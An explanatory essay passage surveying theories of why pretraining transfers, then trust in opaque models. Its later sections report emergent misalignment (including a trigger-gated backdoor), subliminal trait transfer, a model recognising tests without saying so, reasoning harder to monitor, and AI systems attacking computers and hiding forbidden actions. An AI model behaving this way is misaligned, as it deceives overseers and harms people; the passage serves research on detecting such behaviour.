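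Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, showed that this matters in trained networks. They cut pictures of handwritten digits in half and used the top and bottom as the two views. A linear classifier then predicted the digit from the representation of the top half. When it used the raw pixels instead, it classified about 85% of the digits correctly.

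One set of experiments used encoders that are reversible by design, so the true mutual information is at its maximum whatever the weights. Training one of these encoders on a contrastive objective still raised the classifier's accuracy. When another was trained to make the classifier fail, accuracy fell well below the result for raw pixels. The mutual information was the same in every case, so it can't explain the differences in accuracy.

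The team also varied the critic, the function that scores whether two representations belong together. A more flexible critic can give a tighter bound on the mutual information. The most flexible critic they tried gave a tighter bound with one of the two estimators, but its features barely beat raw pixels. The simplest critic gave the loosest bound but better features. In another test, they trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network to reach the same value of the bound. The convolutional features were clearly better, although both networks reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

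The test on half-digits is very small, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that more information always means better features. The bounds also measure information poorly. With 128 candidates, the contrastive bound cannot exceed log 128, or 4.85, and showing that two views share 20 units of information would take about 485 million candidates. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, 2019) found that the existing lower bounds become either biased or very variable when the information is large.

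Tschannen and colleagues suggested that contrastive losses work because the encoder learns a useful distance between examples. This fits a result on speech recordings, where negatives from the same speaker gave better features than negatives from all speakers. With negatives chosen this way, the loss is no longer a valid bound on mutual information, but the encoder has to represent something other than the voice.

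### Learning as compression

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered another general account in a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. His account is based on the equivalence of prediction and compression. A program that gives the next symbol a probability p can store that symbol in log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions make smaller files.

Let X be the unlabelled data, Y the data for the downstream task, and C the size of a file after compression. A good compressor should satisfy

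C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y),

because it can use patterns in X to shorten Y. The saving measures the structure that the two share. For the 1,000 photographs in ten clusters from the first section, listed in random order, the saving is typically close to 990 bits if the labels respect the clusters, and zero if they come from coin tosses.

Sutskever doesn't assume that unlabelled data will help. The aim is low regret, which means that no other method could have got much more out of the same data. The ideal compressor achieves this. Its output has length K(Y | X), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints Y when it is allowed to consult X. For any rival compressor C,

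K(Y | X) ≤ C(Y | X) + the length of a program for C + a constant,

since one way to print Y is to include the rival's program and run it.

Nobody can build this compressor, because finding the shortest program that produces the data would mean trying every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Sutskever responds that a large neural network can carry out many small programs and that gradient descent searches among them, which would make training a small-scale version of the ideal search.

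That last step is an analogy. No theorem shows that gradient descent finds anything close to the shortest program, and networks with nearly equal losses can transfer quite differently. The guarantee is also weak for small tasks. A list of 1,000 yes-or-no labels never takes much more than 1,000 bits to describe, which is about 125 characters of code, so the inequality is useless if the rival's program is longer than that. Finally, K measures how well a program could predict Y from the whole of X. It doesn't describe a representation, so we can't use it to predict whether a linear probe will work.

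According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a questioner at the talk raised the further difficulty that the order of the data affects neural network training but not Kolmogorov complexity.

### Information for a learner with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tried to repair the compression account by limiting the learner's computing time. They consider only programs P that finish within a time T, and take the one that minimises

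|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to store the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure a learner can extract, and time-bounded entropy is whatever still looks random to the learner.

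The time limit makes a large difference for pseudorandom numbers, which a short program computes from a short seed. A learner with unlimited time could find the seed, so for that learner the whole list contains hardly any information. Finzi and colleagues proved that for a learner with a realistic time limit, the output of a secure generator has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, meaning that it looks like noise and there is almost nothing to learn from it.

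They can't search through all programs either, so they estimate epiplexity from training runs. A simple version adds up how far each token's prediction error is above the final level. Suppose the error on varied text falls evenly from 10 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there. The estimate is ½ × 7 × 1,000,000, or 3.5 million bits. If the data is one sentence repeated endlessly, the error might fall from 10 to 0 within 1,000 tokens, which gives 5,000 bits. On random digits the error never falls, so the estimate is zero.

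Of three datasets measured this way, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random, such as the exact pixel values. Finzi and colleagues think these results help explain why pretraining on text transfers more broadly than pretraining on images.

A chess experiment trained two models on the same games. One saw the moves and then the resulting board, while the other saw the board first and had to work out the moves. The board-first order gave a worse training loss but higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the two models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first model was much better at judging which side was ahead. The order of the data therefore affected both epiplexity and performance on other tasks, and the model with higher epiplexity transferred better despite its worse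 training loss.

Some evidence also comes from a language model with 1.3 billion weights. An existing method for choosing text during pretraining had improved the model's results on downstream tasks, and Finzi and colleagues found that the chosen text had higher epiplexity than text sampled in the usual way.

These are only a few comparisons. A bigger problem is that the definition of epiplexity doesn't include the downstream task. Chess games have more epiplexity than the small photographs, but nobody would pretrain on chess to recognise leaf diseases. Finzi and colleagues say that a high value doesn't guarantee good results on any particular task.

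### A condition that links pretraining to the task

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, do include the task. They assume that a hidden variable z, such as the condition of a leaf, connects the input x with the label y. Once we know z, x gives no further information about y. Learning then has two phases:

1. Fit a model of how x and z are related to m unlabelled examples, by choosing the model that makes those examples most probable.
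2. Keep that model fixed, and use n labelled examples to learn how y depends on z.

The first phase can fail completely. Suppose x is a list of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and z is Ax for some unknown matrix A. The inputs have the same distribution whatever A is, so, as in the coin-tossing laboratory, even unlimited unlabelled data gives no information about z.

To rule out such cases, Ge and colleagues require pretraining to be informative:

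error in the relation between x and z ≤ κ × error in the distribution of x.

Each error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the learned model and the true model assign to any event. The first error is measured after harmless changes, such as renaming the clusters. For contrastive learning, the right-hand side also covers information about which pairs of examples are similar. In the example with the matrix A, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side isn't, so no value of κ works.

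If the condition holds, the extra error on the downstream task is at most about

κ·√(C₁/m) + √(C₂/n),

leaving out constants and logarithms. C₁ measures how many different models of x and z are possible, and C₂ how many ways y could depend on z. The corresponding guarantee for training on labels alone is √(C₃/n), where C₃ covers both choices at once and is usually much larger than C₂.

One worked case has K clusters in d dimensions, where C₁ is dK and C₂ is K. With 10 clusters, 1,000 dimensions, 10 million unlabelled examples and 1,000 labels, the guarantee is 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13 if we set κ and the other constants to 1. With the labels alone, the guarantee is 3.2, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

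This comparison is weaker than it looks because both figures are upper bounds. The theorem for this case also requires cluster centres to be at least 100·√(d·log K) apart, here about 4,800 standard deviations, while two examples from the same cluster are typically only about 45 apart. With roughly 100 labels per cluster, a classifier that copied the label of the nearest labelled example would find the right cluster without any pretraining.

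The condition is more valuable than the numbers because it can be stated for any method that fits Ge and colleagues' framework, whereas many earlier theorems assume something about one particular objective. Ge and colleagues propose checking the condition for each new method. For real photographs, though, this would require knowing the true relation between the pictures and z, which pretraining is supposed to find. The theory also assumes that training finds the most probable model, so it does not include the optimiser's effects.

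### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, take a different approach and start from the training process. They don't claim to have a complete theory. They argue that one is emerging, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with the branches of physics, and they give five lines of evidence:

- Solvable cases. Researchers can calculate exactly how some simplified networks learn.
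- Useful limits. Very wide or very deep networks often become easier to describe when we treat them as infinite.
- Simple empirical laws. As developers add data, weights or computation, the test loss falls along a predictable curve called a power law.
- Understandable settings. Theory can now specify how the learning rate should change with a network's width, so engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.
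- Universal behaviour. Networks with different architectures often learn similar functions and similar representations.

Most theorems in earlier sections give worst-case guarantees, which hold for every encoder with a given loss and are often very loose. Learning mechanics is an attempt to predict what happens in an average training run. Simon and colleagues compare it to the gas laws, which describe the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They want the theory to use quantities that anyone can measure and to make predictions that experiments could prove wrong.

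This seems a better aim for explaining transfer, since engineers use the encoders that training actually produces, not the worst ones that theory allows. But the theory explains little about transfer so far. Its best results concern the loss and the learning rate, and the loss alone doesn't determine how well features transfer.

Simon and colleagues' discussion of representations mostly cites evidence that separately trained networks come to have similar ones, and suggests that structure common to their data may be the cause. They acknowledge that the result depends on how researchers measure similarity. Their list of open problems includes how to define a feature, in what sense different networks learn the same features, and what a theory of natural data would look like. They expect a theory to solve the problems on the list within about a decade.

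### The sceptics' case

Many researchers and engineers doubt that this programme will succeed. Their main complaint is that theory has had little to do with the most advanced models and mostly explains results that were already known. The rules for learning rates are the best example of practical use, but critics point out that engineers could have found them by trial and error, or with a much simpler model. The power laws for the loss are useful too, but researchers found them by measurement, and no theory can yet reliably predict how steep the curve will be for a new dataset.

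Simon and colleagues reply that understanding small parts of the system is already useful, and that major sciences took decades to develop. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that understanding the parts will lead to a theory of large language models.

Other sceptics think the field is studying the wrong thing and needs a theory of data first. Experiments in 2016 showed that ordinary networks can memorise random labels. The same architecture and optimiser that work well on new photographs after training on real labels must fail on them after training on random ones, so the difference lies in the data.

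A theory of data would not be enough by itself. Saunshi and colleagues found that when two architectures are trained on the same pictures, one can learn useful features while the other learns almost useless ones. Simon and colleagues also think that a theory must cover both data and architecture. The sceptics are right that theory can't yet predict transfer in frontier models, but this doesn't show that it never will.

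### The explanations compared

In the table, a large model is one with at least a billion weights.

| Explanation | What it assumes | What it predicts | Tested on large models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better starting weights | Fine-tuning stays near the pretrained solution | The largest gains come when labels are scarce | Not directly |
| Sentence completion | Next-word probabilities reveal the label | Predicting words better improves classification | No, only on a small GPT-2 |
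| Views from hidden classes | The two views are independent once we know the class | A low contrastive loss gives a low classification error | No |
| Stable properties of views | The label depends on what the two views share | Which properties the encoder keeps | No, but on standard ImageNet encoders |
| Filling in hidden parts | The label explains most of what the visible and hidden parts have in common | A linear probe needs few labels | No |
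| Architecture and optimiser | They keep training away from useless solutions | Networks with equal loss can transfer differently | No, only on small networks |
| Shared structure of the world | Different kinds of data record the same events | Better networks become more alike | Yes, with mixed results |
| Mutual information | Useful features keep the most information | Tighter bounds give better features | No, and false on small networks |
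| Compression with limited time | Learned structure is reusable | Data with more learnable structure transfers more broadly | Yes, at 1.3 billion weights |
| Informative pretraining | A good model of the inputs reveals what determines the label | Unlabelled data reduces the need for labels | No |
| Learning mechanics | Large networks follow simple average laws | The loss and good learning rates | Yes, but not for transfer |

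The explanations that engineers have tested on large models provide little information about particular tasks. Other explanations do connect features to a task, but they rely on assumptions that nobody has verified for large models and natural data.

### Natural data has no mathematical description

A theory that starts from the data needs a description shorter than the data itself. Researchers know of several regularities in data. Images and sounds each have similar patterns of variation at different scales, and word frequencies in many languages follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on.

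Regularities such as Zipf's law aren't enough to explain why pretraining helps. Sinha and colleagues pretrained a model on random words that preserved Zipf's law, but this added less than five points on a test of whether a passage answers a question, compared with 30 points from pretraining on normal text.

Simon and colleagues ask whether a small set of statistics might determine what a network learns. If so, a theory could use those statistics in place of the full dataset, but nobody knows which ones. A theory could not predict the result of training if it needed the trained network, even though that network does, in a sense, contain a description of its data.

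### Nobody has defined the useful tasks

Even a perfect description of every possible photograph would not determine the labels. Each theorem that covers a downstream task therefore includes a number for how well the task suits the data, such as the recoverability B in the theory of stable properties. But calculating B requires the labels, so it can be calculated only for a task that someone has already specified.

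A general theory has to specify which tasks it covers. Including every possible labelling doesn't help, because every encoder is then equally good on average, by the no-free-lunch theorem. Meng and colleagues start from a list of future tasks, but someone has to write that list. People can easily see that translating into Spanish is more like translating into Portuguese than like checking a proof, but no known formula derives this from the three tasks' loss functions.

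An average-case theory has the same difficulty, because averaging over useful tasks would require a probability for each task, and those probabilities depend on what people will want to do. Averaging over random starting weights is straightforward because the programmer chose their distribution.

### Training is solved only in simple cases

The best-understood networks with several layers only multiply their input by matrices. For two such layers, under special starting conditions, each feature grows independently. If s is its current strength and σ its final strength, then in suitable units of time

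ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

A feature's strength, s, grows slowly at first, then quickly, and stops at σ. Starting from s = 0.001, a feature with σ = 10 reaches half its final strength after 0.46 units of time, while one with σ = 1 takes 3.45. Strong features therefore appear first, which agrees with the finding that reconstruction learns large differences in pixels before small ones. However, the finished network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

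Another solvable case is a very wide network whose weights barely move during training. It can learn complicated functions, and theorists can calculate its expected error quite accurately. But its hidden representations hardly change from their random starting values, so theorists can't use it to explain how useful features develop.

The matrix networks learn features but compute only linear functions, while the very wide networks compute nonlinear functions without learning features. A few solvable models learn features and compute nonlinear functions, usually for artificial inputs such as random numbers from a bell curve. No common framework covers these models. Simon and colleagues list finding such a framework as their first open problem, and they leave open whether it would apply to self-supervised learning.

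## How far can a system be trusted when its features are not understood?

Without a general theory, people who deploy a pretrained network rely mainly on tests of the finished system. A test gives direct evidence only about the kinds of input it includes. Suppose a leaf classifier correctly labels all 10,000 new photographs in a random sample of those that farmers send in. A classifier with an error rate of p would label them all correctly with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.03%. We can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.03%. At that rate, a service handling 10 million requests a day could still make 3,000 mistakes a day.

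The guarantee also depends on farmers continuing to send the same kinds of photograph. If some kinds become up to 100 times as common, the limit on the error rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. The test sets no limit on the error rate for kinds of photograph that could not have appeared in it.

If we knew what the features represent, we could predict some failures that we can't predict from a test score alone. For example, if the classifier uses brown spots to detect rust, it will probably fail on a healthy variety with brown-spotted leaves, and we can predict this without a photograph of that variety.

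Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that because nobody understands the internal mechanisms of large models, developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. He added that the same ignorance makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the risks are real.

### Aspirin and railway axles

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in his 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long used lithium to treat bipolar disorder though its mechanism is still uncertain. They have also adopted treatments on the basis of plausible theories, and trials later showed that those treatments were useless or harmful. London concluded that measuring a system's accuracy and reliability in its intended use is more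 important than demanding an explanation.

Engineering has similar cases. In the 1850s and 1860s, before anyone knew how cracks formed in railway axles, August Wöhler worked out how much stress an axle could survive for a given number of turns. He did this by loading axles repeatedly until they broke.

The comparison works well for the leaf classifier because its weights stay fixed, it answers one question, and an expert can check a sample of its answers every month. A trial at several farms would be better than a trial at one, because the classifier could pass at a single farm by relying on something specific to that farm, just as a classifier that relies on a hospital's scanner can pass every test at that hospital.

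It works less well for a language model that people use for anything they can type. A drug trial tests a stated use at a stated dose, and the patients' bodies are alike in most relevant ways. An assistant may get a request unlike any in its tests, and developers often fine-tune it after the tests are over. It may also behave differently because it is being tested, which no aspirin tablet can do. When Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where its internal activity indicated that it had recognised a test, although its written output didn't mention this. (Activations are the numbers a network computes inside its layers.)

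So London's argument supports trusting a fixed system for a stated use. It gives much less support once the use or the weights change, and two discoveries from 2025 show that changing the weights can have very unexpected effects.

### Insecure code and general malice

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the reply contains code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

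In one variation, the flawed code appeared in training only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so random testing would almost certainly have missed the problem.

The most informative control kept the code the same but changed the users' requests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the requests presented the flawed code as material for a security course. The code therefore can't be the whole cause.

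One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model's estimate of what kind of author it is imitating. Text on the web comes from many kinds of author, and recognising the kind helps to predict the next word, so pretraining has a reason to produce such a feature. Here is an example with invented numbers. The prior probability that an author is malicious is 1%, and a malicious author is ten times as likely as an honest one to supply flawed code without a warning. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each example multiplies them by ten:

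| Flawed programs from the same author | Probability that the author is malicious |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

If the request comes from a security course, malicious and well-meaning authors would both supply the flaw, so the examples leave the probability that the author is malicious at 1%. A malicious author would also give bad advice on other subjects, which explains why the bad behavior spreads to them.

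*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested for such a feature directly. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data turned out to share a small set of directions in the model's activations before any fine-tuning. To remove one direction u, of length 1, from a representation h, the program computes

h′ = h − (u·h)u,

which leaves nothing along u for later layers to read. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning at all, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, and larger additions had larger effects. This is strong evidence that the directions help to cause the behaviour in the models tested.

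The same paper also shows how hard the behaviour is to block. Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead of the activations still left a rate of 26.6%, presumably because other weights learned in training produced the same activations. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency either. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased misalignment. That fits the author explanation, since someone who gives bad advice about both medicine and money is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives bad advice about only one.

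The effect occurs in many model families and sizes, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), and needs only a very small change to the weights. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest change tried, replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + baᵀ, where a and b are lists of numbers. For an input x the layer then computes

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a·x)b.

The adapter can therefore only change how much of one direction, b, it adds to the layer's output, and this is enough to change behaviour on many subjects. This broad effect would be hard to explain if the relevant feature were not already in the model.

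Researchers still disagree about the cause, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the competing explanations come from different models and training set-ups, so nobody can yet test them against one another. The percentages also change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and a damaged model that writes nonsense can look like a malicious one. The paper's benchmark measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each fine-tuned model with one trained on matched harmless data.

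Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for a theory of transfer in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They recorded a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also uses the base model's representations, measuring their similarity to examine whether the spread of misalignment is surprising given that model, or only to people who think of code and enslavement as separate subjects.

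### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the second case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a small version of GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every reply that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

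Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way. When the teacher had been fine-tuned on insecure code, the student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the format filter discarded 23–38% of the data in the number experiments. Searching the remaining data for references to owls would have found nothing.

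Cloud and colleagues proved that something like this must happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights and take small steps. Δ is the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs, on some unrelated inputs, with respect to its weights.

1. The teacher's outputs on those inputs change by about JΔ.
2. The student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size η, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ.
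3. The dot product of this change with Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative.

The teacher's change Δ went downhill on the loss for the trait, so the student's change cannot go uphill, whatever the inputs were.

The size of the effect depends on the input used to train the student. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and the trait's strength is 2a + b. The teacher's weights have moved by (0.2, 0.1), which raises its trait by 0.5. On one unrelated input the network outputs a + b, so the teacher's output has risen by 0.3. Training a student to match that output moves its weights by (0.15, 0.15) and raises its trait by 0.45. On another input the network outputs a − b, and training the student to match the teacher there moves its weights by (0.05, −0.05) and raises its trait by only 0.05.

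This argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the gap between its outputs and the teacher's then reflects the different starting points as well as the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait usually didn't pass between models with different starting weights. They also trained a small network on handwritten digits, then had a student with the same starting weights imitate the network's extra outputs, which were unrelated to the digits, on images of pure noise. The student then classified more than half of real digits correctly.

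Follow-up studies in 2026 contradict each other about when the effect occurs. Much of the disagreement concerns LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes less compute and restricts each weight matrix to a low-rank change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights could change freely. It also found that students fine-tuned with a standard instruction at the start of each example didn't show the trait when that instruction was missing.

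*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the pretraining text and its order, model size and architecture. It reports that the teacher and student need not share any of these, and that LoRA isn't necessary. One possible reason for the conflict is that some of its students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token. These contain far more information than a list of sampled numbers, so a weak effect would be easier to detect.

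These results are consistent with the theorem of Cloud and colleagues, which shows that a shared start is sufficient in an idealised case but leaves open whether it is necessary. They conflict with the view in a 2026 paper. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* treats the teacher as practically a random network that turns a preference into a pattern of numbers. On this account, a student can recover the preference from the pattern only if it has the same internal structure as the teacher, so the two networks must start out alike unless training on similar data produces that structure. The dispute is therefore partly about whether separately trained networks learn the same features. The evidence from pictures and captions supported this only for broad categories.

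Researchers agree more about which parts of the data matter. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Hiding these positions from the student mostly removed the effect. The paper's own method looks for an acquired trait in the student's weight changes and doesn't need the training data, so it could help a developer who receives a fine-tuned model from someone else. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that several studies also found the effect brittle, which makes it an unreliable way to pass on a trait. But a developer can't assume that data is harmless just because its content looks harmless.

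### Why a successful probe doesn't show that a feature is used

In principle, a developer could look for problems inside the network instead of waiting for them to appear in its behaviour. The linear probe is the simplest tool for this, but it tests whether information can be extracted from a representation, and the network itself may never use that information.

Suppose a leaf's representation has two numbers, h₁ for rust and h₂ for the light, each +1 or −1, and the next layer computes 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe that reads h₂ identifies the light perfectly, but changing h₂ doesn't affect the output because its weight is 0. Similarly, probes of the Othello networks that Rofin and colleagues studied could partly recover the contents of squares that had no bearing on the next legal moves.

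A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the dishonest examples are longer than the honest ones, a probe for honesty might detect length instead, and would then fail on a short lie.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues compare difficulties in AI interpretability to a brain-imaging experiment (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025). In 2009 researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and a standard analysis detected apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Someone who probes 40 layers for 25 properties runs 1,000 tests, and about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

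Méloux and colleagues cite work in which probes and several other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against alternatives. An untrained network of the same architecture is one useful comparison.

Intervening on a feature gives better evidence than probing that the network uses it. In the leaf example, changing h₁ reverses the output and changing h₂ does nothing. The experiments that removed or added the persona directions also tested features by intervening, and a probe could not have provided the same evidence. Interventions can mislead too, because they may push the network into states that no real input produces. Méloux and colleagues also include causal analyses among the methods that have produced explanations of random networks.

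### Individual neurons are easier to read than researchers thought

For several years, most researchers thought that a network's neurons, its individual units, were a poor place to look for features. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features in overlapping groups of neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features into cleaner ones.

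In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls each a pole. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata began at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

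Two other groups reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's behaviour can be explained with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in an Anthropic research programme, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

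Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much a network's predictions depend on its most active neurons. In a Qwen model made of many specialised sub-networks (experts), they kept the 7.8% of expert neurons with the strongest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. The prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, though, which makes the task fairly easy. Distinguishing a neuron for Colorado from one for Utah would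 be harder.

A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 were not understood, roughly Cammarata's figure for a different model, more than 8,000 unexplained neurons would take part in predicting each token. Even if we could describe every neuron correctly, we would not know from those descriptions alone what the neurons do together.

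Neurons already have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their originals, neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of the models were examples of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. Fine-tuning had reused functions that neurons already had from pretraining. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

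Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In a test of behaviour, such a model would appear to have unlearned the knowledge because it gives wrong answers, but it would still have the features needed for the right ones.

### Anthropic's interpretability team changes its priorities

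For years the team's main aim had been a full account of how neural networks work, built up from interpretable components. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that it now gives priority to research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons come largely from what current models do:

- Models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who reads only the text may therefore miss a problem.
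- AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what was going on inside the model when it acted.
- Developers need to anticipate how training will change a model's behaviour in the future.

When Amodei wrote in 2025, no unexpected behaviour had yet become a major concern. The incidents on Lindsey's list make it more urgent to understand these systems. They are also why the team can't wait for a complete account, which Lindsey says has proved difficult to obtain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress by experiment.

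Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 with their natural language autoencoders, which are among the more promising tools. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. The training objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, although in practice it read as plausible and became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

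In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the neuron results, which might seem to favour the older, more ambitious programme, but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether they apply to those companies' own models. The essay adds that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour. Neuron descriptions share part of the weakness of ordinary tests here, because a description that is accurate on the passages researchers have tried could still be wrong about unusual ones.

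### What success at many tasks implies about the inside

Another approach is to infer what a system must contain from its success, without examining its internals. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. The world model here is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

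The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an action taken in s leads to s′ with probability 0.3, and the agent can always return to s to try again. We give the agent a goal that it can meet by trying the action 100 times and reaching s′ either at most k times or more than k times. It has to commit to one of these outcomes at the start.

| k | Chance of "at most k" | Chance of "more than k" |
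|---|---|---|
| 28 | 38% | 62% |
| 29 | 46% | 54% |
| 30 | 55% | 45% |
| 31 | 63% | 37% |

Suppose we also know that on every goal the agent's chance of success is at least 80% of the best possible. It must then choose "more than" when k is 28 or less and "at most" when k is 31 or more. At 29 and 30 the two options have similar enough chances of success that either choice meets the 80% requirement. By finding where the agent switches, we learn that the probability is about 0.3 without looking inside the agent or watching the action ourselves.

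Longer goals give better estimates. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) restates the result that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals of depth n, so making goals four times as long halves the error.

The original theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent, and an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. The agent must meet the performance condition for every goal in the family, including the hardest, and one-step goals are not enough. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which controls a room's temperature by a simple rule and needs no model of how the room warms up. The network that predicted orbits without representing the force doesn't contradict the theorem, because it only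 predicted positions and nobody tested it on long-term goals.

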